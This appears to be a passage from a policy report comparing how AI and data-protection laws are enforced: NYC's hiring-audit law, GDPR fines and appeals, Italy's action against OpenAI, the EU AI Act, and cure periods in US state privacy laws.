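Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example passes this "four-fifths rule," which is a rule of thumb rather than the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to take any particular action based on the results. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer might well be breaking the laws against discrimination.

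The ratio is also uncertain because the example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Missing data is common in real audits too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. On the extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the other applicants, 28 per cent could have been.

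For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women, which is their rate divided by the men's rate, is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit would not have to include that number.

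The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether high scorers do the job well. An employer can rely on an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants, provided the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores, which do not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

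### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed.

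| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The study does not support the conclusion that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because the students could not tell from a website why an employer had posted nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the definition. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may be using a covered tool illegally, because it has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit it prefers to keep private.

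Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply openly, but they cannot calculate a violation rate because outsiders do not know how many employers the law covers. When the team emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

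A company can have a rational motive to withhold a bad audit, because publishing a ratio of 0.6 would help a lawyer preparing a discrimination suit, while withholding it risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day from a department that may never notice. Many companies published unflattering results anyway. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53 per cent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

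### Complaints from people who cannot see the violation

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This can work when victims know that something has gone wrong, but rejected applicants usually get a polite email or no reply, and cannot tell whether software or a person turned them down.

In its instructions, DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant would normally learn about the tool from the notice. If the employer illegally failed to send one, she is unlikely to know what to put in the complaint, or that she has anything to complain about, so DCWP is less likely to hear about more serious violations.

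In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints under the law. She said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach". This is reasonable for employers who misunderstand a new law, but it gives no incentive to employers who have read the law and decided not to publish audit results.

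Local Law 144 preserves any existing rights applicants have to sue but does not create a new one. Adding a private right of action would solve only part of the problem. Statutory damages could attract lawyers, but applicants would still need some facts to start a case, and a right to sue would not give them more than they have now.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

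The word "potential" matters because state auditors also have trouble establishing whether a tool is covered. But the definition alone cannot explain why they found 17 times as many problems as DCWP in the same companies, so at least some of the gap must come from how DCWP conducted its reviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the accuracy of those reviews and the handling of complaints. His staff made test calls to 311, the city's help line, and 75 per cent of them went wrong, according to the HR website Employsome. Even an applicant who suspected a violation might therefore have struggled to report it.

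According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those are the employers an enforcer most needs to find, but a review of public websites mainly catches companies that comply only in part, such as one that posts an audit but omits the notice, and misses those that post nothing.

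### A more aggressive department

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits, so its business would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

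This adds technical capacity, but it is too early to say whether it will be used to investigate hiring algorithms. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, and that its head plans to use data analysis in wage and hour cases. A wage case starts with workers who know roughly what they earned, whereas investigators looking into hiring tools would first have to find out who uses them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025.

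### How vendors responded

Most employers rent their hiring tools from software vendors, which have no duties under Local Law 144. Many vendors still got involved because their customers needed audits. Some commissioned an audit of their own tool and published it or gave it to employers. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue. Sharing an audit is cheap and the rules allow it, but readers learn little from a shared audit about any single employer.

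Others used the audits as advertising. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing firm, Eticas, also turned compliance into a product by building software to streamline the audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), describes the software and the shortcomings they found in the law while building it. Whether auditors can be strict with the companies that hire them is a separate problem.

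### Did hiring become fairer?

Wright and colleagues concluded that the design of New York City's audit law makes it impossible for researchers to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for both 2023 and 2024 from 13 employers or vendors, but could not tell whether changes in the ratios came from a better tool, a new version or a different set of applicants. Some of the second audits appeared to reuse data from the first.

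In the one reported change in conduct, a company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. This went beyond paperwork, but it made hiring fairer only if the recruiters who took over were less biased than the software, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

Supporters can fairly defend Local Law 144 as a first attempt. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents it as the first law of its kind in the nation. Before it, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, and now researchers have more than a hundred audits to study. Few employers may have posted audits partly because few use the tools that the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry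 report found that more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. But an employer can use such software to store and sort applications without using it to score anyone, and the 23 employers who said that the law did not apply to them may have been right.

This defence is hard to assess because the city never collected the information needed to test it. "Low use" could mean that few employers let software influence their hiring, or that many do but keep its weight just below the threshold in DCWP's rules. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcer before they use a covered tool. That would help with employers who admit they are covered. To reach the rest, the city could require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of how it uses the score and, if it claims to be exempt, why. DCWP could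 then check a random sample of the statements against the employers' hiring records.

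## European data protection law and the EU AI Act

Fines under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can exceed a billion euros, and Meta has received one that large. By comparison, an employer that breaks New York City's hiring law risks $1,500 a day. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles data about people in Europe, including developers that train models on web pages or users' chats. Many of the authorities that enforce it are small, so its record helps show whether very large fines can make up for a regulator's lack of staff.

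### Fines that grow with the company

The GDPR's maximum fine for the more serious violations is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion, whereas California's frontier AI law caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, regardless of the developer's size.

Turnover can mean that of the whole corporate group. A Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for storing personal data too long, a sum it based on ILVA's own turnover. A higher court sought guidance from the EU's Court of Justice, used the group's turnover instead and raised the fine to about €200,700. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the case. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate.)

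But only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB data cited in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). At that rate, the expected penalty for the €50 billion company would be at most €26 million, and a profitable way of using people's data could easily earn more. The rate for a large platform is probably higher, because an authority is more likely to fine a company over its core business than over one unanswered email, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

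### One lead authority for each company

When a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment is the lead authority. This rule, known as the one-stop shop, spares companies from dealing with some thirty regulators at once. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision.

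Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead data protection regulator for all four. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 per cent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). PPC Land, citing industry commentary, puts the commission's staff at 175, which would mean about 92 new cases a year per employee. Most of these cases are presumably small, but the large ones take years. The inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European data to China ran from September 2021 to April 2025.

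Portugal's data protection authority has a different bottleneck, its paper-based procedure. Defendants must submit paper originals and duplicates, which staff then scan and return. In 2025, the authority opened 3,201 cases, carried out 244 inspections and imposed two fines.

Other national authorities and the EDPB can correct a lenient lead authority. After eleven national authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, the EDPB required a higher fine, which came to €225 million in 2021. The EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2025, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus. There may also have been few large cases that year, since Ireland imposed only four fines.

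The EDPB also tries to build data protection authorities' technical capacity. It hires outside experts to write guides, including one on privacy risks in large language models, and gives authorities free software for auditing websites. In October 2025, 50 people from 24 countries attended its training event on AI and AI auditing. These efforts are useful but small compared with the engineering staff of a single large developer.

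### Complaints and compensation

Anyone can complain to a data protection authority, and can go to court if the authority fails to handle the complaint. This is a stronger right than New York's job applicants or California's watchdogs have, but it doesn't guarantee a quick outcome. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Meta on the day the GDPR took effect. More than six and a half years later, in January 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the Irish Data Protection Commission's objections to investigating further.

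People can also sue companies for compensation, but the GDPR has no statutory damages. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must show actual damage, though the damage can be slight and need not be financial. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for someone whose only harm was losing control of personal data taken from Facebook. A claim of that size is worth a lawyer's time only if thousands of people join it, and collective claims are easier to bring in some European countries than in others. Most pressure on companies therefore comes from the authorities.

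### Four billion euros in fines, 20 million collected

National authorities imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, worth about €1.15 billion. Ireland and France accounted for 88 per cent of that amount, and almost all of Ireland's share came from the TikTok case. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, which averaged about €865 each.

Imposing a fine is easier than collecting it. Foxe (2026), in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*, reported figures that the Irish commission had released under freedom of information law:

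| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | over €530 million | €125,000 |

The commission has collected about 0.5 per cent of the total. It cannot collect a fine while the company's appeal is pending, and most of the companies have appealed. Many of the appeals depended on a challenge by WhatsApp at the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2026. The EDPB lists seven more challenges to its decisions, by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok, as pending.

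An uncollected fine can still deter a company, since it may eventually have to pay, but delay makes the fine cheaper. For a company that earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, paying €100 million seven years late is equivalent to paying about €51 million on time, ignoring interest charges and lawyers' fees.

Very large fines also make appeals more attractive. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but found that the regulator had never assessed whether the company was negligent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Even a one-in-five chance of such a result would have been worth about €149 million to Amazon, so the company had good reason to spend heavily on lawyers. Raising a penalty can therefore lower its chance of surviving an appeal, particularly when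 the regulator has few staff to defend it.

Some authorities have obtained more through orders than through fines. Ireland's decision on TikTok also required the company to suspend its data transfers to China, subject to an appeal. In late 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, after regulators had rejected its earlier legal justifications for using their data. The change was costly for Meta, although users who must pay to refuse do not have an entirely free choice.

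### Consent banners and tracking

The GDPR's most visible effect is the consent banner, which asks website visitors for permission to track them. By one estimate, 62 per cent of European websites displayed a consent notice soon after the law took effect. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues checked whether the banners were legal. In September 2019 they scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, then still in the EU, and found 680 that used banner software from one of the five leading suppliers. They checked these sites for three conditions: the visitor had to make an active choice, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites, or about 80, met all three.

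The design of a consent banner affects what people choose. In an experiment with 40 participants, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. An earlier study they describe found that ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16 to 83.55 per cent. Companies that profit from tracking therefore have good reason to prefer banners that steer people towards consent. Of 300 news websites in a study cited by *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), 297 used manipulative designs.

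A lawful consent banner provides a document and a procedure, but the law aims to control what happens to people's data, and a website can track visitors whatever its banner looks like. Researchers who examined the signals that banners send to advertisers found that 12.3 per cent of 1,426 sites reported consent before the visitor had made a choice.

Studies suggest that tracking fell modestly. One study of 2,000 high-traffic sites found that banner software reduced tracking, but 90 per cent of the sites still used cookies that could identify individuals. Another, covering February to September 2018, found fewer outside trackers on private websites and little change on public ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors just after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of the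 year. Websites may have cut back because they feared early enforcement, then returned to their old vendors when little came. None of these studies measured whether people suffered less harm from the misuse of their data.

Nouwens and colleagues proposed that small regulators focus on the companies that supply banners to websites. The five suppliers held about 58 per cent of the market, so an authority that made them change their templates could fix thousands of websites without opening a case against each one. An authority with a few dozen investigators could also monitor five companies much more easily than ten thousand. However, suppliers offer many settings because their customers want them, and some customers might move to a laxer supplier.

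France has shown that cookie enforcement can move faster. Cookies also fall under an older e-privacy law that has no lead-authority rule, so the French regulator did not have to wait for Ireland. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, mostly over cookies and advertising. The two fines would account for nearly all of the €487 million in fines that France reported for the year.

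### What Italy obtained from OpenAI in four weeks

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

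In April the Garante offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI made a series of changes. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante's later decision to fine the company, sets out the demands and OpenAI's response.

| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | It published a new privacy notice |
| Let people object to training on their data | It added online forms for objections and opt-outs |
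| Correct false statements about people, or delete their data if correction is impossible | It was still researching correction, and accepted requests by email or form |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | It cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Exclude children on the basis of their declared age | It asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13 |
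| Introduce real age checks by 30 September | It chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages from identity documents or selfies |
| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | It gave a newspaper interview and placed notices, without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the restriction began. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reports that the new forms were available elsewhere in the EU. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) adds that OpenAI extended some of the new information to people outside Europe.

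Some of these changes were more substantial than others. A form that keeps a person's chats out of future training reduces the use of her data if OpenAI honours it, but she cannot check whether it does. Changing the legal basis gave users a right to object but did not change the training itself. A 12-year-old can pass the first age check by entering a false birth year. None of the measures required OpenAI to retrain or delete its existing models.

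Still, the Garante obtained all this in a month from a company with no office in Italy. Unlike a fine, the restriction made OpenAI lose users from the first day, before any final judgment, and OpenAI could end that loss by complying. The demands were fairly cheap to meet, however, so the episode doesn't show that a company would rebuild a model to get back into one country.

### How Italy lost the fine

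The Garante continued investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had lacked age checks. It also held that the company had not properly carried out the 2023 media campaign.

OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach, and the Irish commission recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. OpenAI argued that from that date only the Irish commission could decide the case. The Garante replied that it had referred the continuing violations to Ireland and kept only those that had ended earlier.

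In March 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made its final decision. The judge saw no basis for splitting the case by type of violation, since a court would then have to examine the merits just to determine who had jurisdiction. She also noted that other authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

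Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy has lost the case, and Ireland's jurisdiction comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist at the time. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. They argue that if DeepSeek opened a recognised European office a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine and all the pending ones would be invalid.

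The court's rule has the advantage of a clear cut-off date, which prevents two authorities from claiming the same case. The ruling was made by a single judge at first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal. But if other courts follow it, a company facing investigations in several countries could choose its regulator after the investigations have started. There is no finding that OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary for this purpose, and most large American technology companies have one.

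The judgment did not undo the changes from 2023. OpenAI had challenged the fine and the second campaign, not the order that brought ChatGPT back online.

### Ireland and X's training data

The Irish commission also got its clearest result on training data without a fine. In August 2024, it asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts from the period 7 May to 1 August. In September, X made that commitment permanent, and the commission ended the case.

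X changed its conduct after it had already started using the data. The change covered less than three months of posts, however, and no judge ruled on whether the training was lawful. The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. X, like OpenAI, acted when it faced an immediate stop to something it was doing, so how quickly an authority can act may matter more to AI developers than the maximum fine.

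### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers have had to follow the general-purpose rules since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply with the general-purpose rules.

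On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate a model itself, including through direct technical access or the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model.

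SB 53 gives California no express power to test or withdraw a model. The AI Act also avoids the problem that defeated Italy's case, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, wherever in Europe the developer has its office.

The AI Act gives individuals no right to damages for a violation. They can complain to national authorities, and approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but anyone harmed must usually seek damages under another law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI models therefore depends heavily on the Commission's AI Office.

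In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but these staff also handle research funding, innovation policy and other work. The office can make little use of its right to evaluate models without staff who can design the evaluations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. They also warn that the split between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action. An agent that one company builds on another's model may fall partly under both.

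The absence of a large fine after only four months would be weak evidence about the office, since Ireland's TikTok case took more than three years. The office's requests for information and access would be a better early sign, but many of them may stay confidential.

### The 2021 warning

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) listed the enforcement regime among their main concerns about the Commission's original proposal. They also showed how companies could escape particular rules. The draft banned systems intended to manipulate people in harmful ways, but few sellers would admit to intending this. It also banned some forms of social scoring by public authorities, but the seller of a scoring system could blame the authority that used it, and the authority could say that the score was never decisive. Employers in New York can similarly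 argue that a hiring tool did not decide the outcome.

Legislators addressed some of these problems in the final Act. The ban on manipulation now also covers systems that distort behaviour even if the seller did not intend it, and the ban on social scoring now extends to private companies. The Act also gives individuals a right to complain.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems remain untested because the EU has postponed them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay covers the duty to run a risk management system, which is meant to catch dangers that the other requirements miss. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) described the draft requirements as fairly vague. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following technical standards, so what they do to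 comply will depend largely on whether those standards require specific tests or mainly written procedures.

The high-risk rules do not yet show whether the concern about enforcement is justified, because so far there has been nothing to enforce. The concern fits the GDPR better, since regulators have imposed large fines but collected little of the money. It applies less directly to the AI Office's work on general-purpose models, because the 2021 draft had no separate rules for them and legislators added both the duties and the central enforcer later.

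## Cure periods in state privacy and AI laws

In their first years, the privacy laws of California, Connecticut and Oregon required the attorney general to notify a company of any violation it could fix, then wait out a cure period of 30 or 60 days before taking enforcement action. An attorney general bound by this rule could not have acted as fast as Italy's data protection authority, which restricted ChatGPT ten days after a bug exposed users' conversation titles. Texas and Colorado have since put 60-day cure periods into AI laws.

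### The price of waiting for a letter

Suppose complying with a law costs a company c, whether it complies now or later, and the state sends a notice of a violation with probability p. A company that complies at once pays c, while one that waits pays c only if it receives a notice, so its expected cost is pc. Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever p is below 1. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because a company that fixes the problem within the cure period never pays it.

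Without a cure period, a company that waits risks a penalty F on first detection as well as the cost of the fix. Complying early then pays when

c ≤ p(c + F), or F ≥ c(1 − p)/p

If compliance costs 2 million dollars and the chance of a notice is 0.1, then without a cure period the penalty has to be at least 18 million dollars for waiting to cost a company as much as complying now. With a guaranteed cure, the same company expects to pay 200,000 dollars by waiting. Raising the maximum penalty to a billion dollars would not change that, because a company that cures pays no penalty.

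The Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly’s General Law Committee* (2024) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per wilful violation. At that rate, penalties could in theory reach $18 million with 3,600 violations. That is a small number of violations if a court counts each affected person separately, since Connecticut's law originally applied mainly to companies with data on at least 100,000 people.

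Some companies comply early anyway because they want to obey the law, because their customers ask about it, or because rebuilding a product later would be expensive. In the example, though, waiting is cheaper unless a late fix costs at least ten times as much as an early one.

Legislators can weaken the incentive to wait by making the cure less certain. With the same 2 million dollars and the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty needed varies widely:

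| Rule on cures | Penalty that makes early compliance pay |
|---|---|
| No cure period | $18 million |
| The attorney general offers a cure half the time | $36 million |
| No cure for knowing violations, which the state can prove one time in four | $72 million |
| A cure for everyone | No penalty is large enough |

A discretionary cure period therefore deters violations only if companies believe the attorney general will sometimes refuse to grant it. An exclusion for knowing violations targets companies that have made the calculation above, but the proof is likely to be in their internal emails, and the exclusion gives managers a reason not to ask their lawyers about possible violations. Excluding repeated violations limits a company to one warning without a penalty, which is still enough to make it worthwhile to wait for the first letter before complying.

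If the right to cure has an expiry date, a company's cheapest plan is to comply just before that date, or earlier if it receives a notice of violation. The public then loses the law's protection for a few years rather than indefinitely.

A legislature could also suspend only the penalties during the cure period and let a judge order a company to stop the violation immediately. If an order to pause a product cost the company 18 million dollars in lost sales, it would deter as much as the fine and end the violation sooner.

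### California and the 75 per cent

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to see and delete the data that companies hold about them, and to opt out of its sale. The state's attorney general began enforcing it in July 2020. The law firm ZwillGen explained that a company violated the act only if it failed to fix the problem within 30 days of a notice, so the state could not penalise a company before that period ended.

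In July 2021, Rob Bonta announced that 75 per cent of the businesses notified had acted to come into compliance within the 30-day cure period. Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021) adds that the other 25 per cent were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so they had not necessarily refused to comply. The 75 per cent may also include businesses that took steps towards compliance without fully complying.

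The cure rate would probably also be high if every company waited for a notice before complying. Once the notice arrives, the state is already aware of the suspected violation, and a company that still does nothing risks a penalty on top of the cost of the fix. The 75 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the companies that received no notice, which are the ones a law has to influence if the enforcer is small. Compliance Week noted that California had not publicly announced any fines in the first year.

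Bonta tried to raise the chance of detection without hiring more investigators. His office released an online tool that helped consumers email any business that lacked a clear "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, and said such an email might start the 30-day cure period. Private groups play a similar role when they send the 60-day notices required before suing under the Clean Water Act and California's Proposition 65. The law firm Holland & Knight worried that the tool would produce mistaken accusations, because users had to guess a company's revenue and understand the legal meaning of "sale".

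The cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first company to pay a penalty after failing to cure alleged violations. It had let other companies install tracking software on its website in exchange for help with targeting its customers. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, those companies could see which brand of eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a shopper put in her basket, as well as her precise location. Bonta treated the exchange as an undisclosed sale of data. He also alleged that Sephora ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that people can use to opt out of the sale of their data on every website they visit.

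Bonta's office notified Sephora on 25 June 2021, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *CCPA Enforcement*. The letter gave the company 30 days to fix the alleged violations. In August 2022, fourteen months after the letter, Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, disclose its sales of data, honour the browser signal, revise its contracts with service providers and report to the state. A company spokesperson said its practices already complied with the act, Courthouse News reported. The settlement went further than a corrected privacy notice, because honouring the signal changes what happens to people's data.

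### TicketNetwork's missing fix

Connecticut's privacy law took effect in July 2023, with a 60-day cure period for violations the attorney general thought could be fixed. The legislature required the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured. After six months, his office had sent more than a dozen notices, ten of them about privacy policies, but said it was too early to tell how many companies had fixed everything. Every case had needed follow-up, and several companies had made changes that only partly resolved the office's concerns. Connecticut's report is more useful than California's percentage because it distinguishes companies that responded to a notice from companies that fixed the problem.

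By the end of 2024, the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent dozens of notices. More than two dozen came from three "sweeps", in which staff reviewed a batch of privacy notices and wrote to companies whose privacy notices fell short. Nearly all of these companies took steps to comply, according to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025).

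TicketNetwork, an online ticket seller, was an exception. On 9 November 2023, Tong's office told the company that its privacy notice was largely unreadable, left out important rights and offered request tools that were misconfigured or did not work. The company had until 8 January 2024 to fix these problems. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) alleges that it repeatedly claimed to have fixed them when it had not, and was slow to answer follow-up letters. TicketNetwork fixed the problems in December 2024, eleven months late and just before the law's cure provision expired, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025*.

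In July 2025, TicketNetwork agreed to pay $85,000, review its privacy notice every year, and record and report the requests it received from consumers. This was Connecticut's first settlement under the act.

The cure period took up only two of the twenty months between the notice and the settlement, so Tong could have sued in January 2024. His office had six full-time privacy lawyers, who also reviewed about 1,900 data breach notifications in 2024. It may have hoped that one more letter would be enough.

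A cure period depends on the enforcer being able to tell a real fix from a false one, which is harder when the violation is in software rather than a document. Tong's office could check TicketNetwork's claims by reading a web page and clicking on its links. If TicketNetwork had instead claimed to have stopped selling certain data, the office would have needed to see the company's contracts or records, or run a technical test. Connecticut's legislature had funded an in-house technical expert, but the office reported in 2024 that it was struggling to fill the position under the state's existing job classifications.

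### Oregon's letters

Oregon's privacy law took effect in July 2024 with a 30-day cure period. At the end of that year, four people worked on it full time: two lawyers, a policy analyst and a research analyst who specialised in technology. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) on the law's first six months describes 21 cure-letter matters that staff opened and closed. The department also sent "light" letters to 20 data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data), asking them only to mention the Oregon law in their privacy notices.

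The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) on the full first year shows how complaints turned into cases:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 214 |
| Complaints that concerned the privacy law | 130 |
| Left after removing exempt organisations and data | 91 |
| Cure-letter matters opened and closed | 38 |

Some of the 91 were duplicates, and others led to cases that were still open. In a few, the company turned out to be complying or was too small for the law to cover. By the end of September 2025, the total had reached 265 complaints, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025).

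Thirty-eight cases in a year is a respectable number for four people, and far more than they could have taken to court. But the figures depend on complaints, which miss hidden violations in Oregon as they did in New York City. People know when a company has ignored their deletion request, but they seldom find out that a broker has sold their location.

### After the cure periods ended

California's mandatory cure period ended on 1 January 2023, Connecticut's on 1 January 2025 and Oregon's on 1 January 2026. All three attorneys general can still give companies time to fix a violation, but no longer have to.

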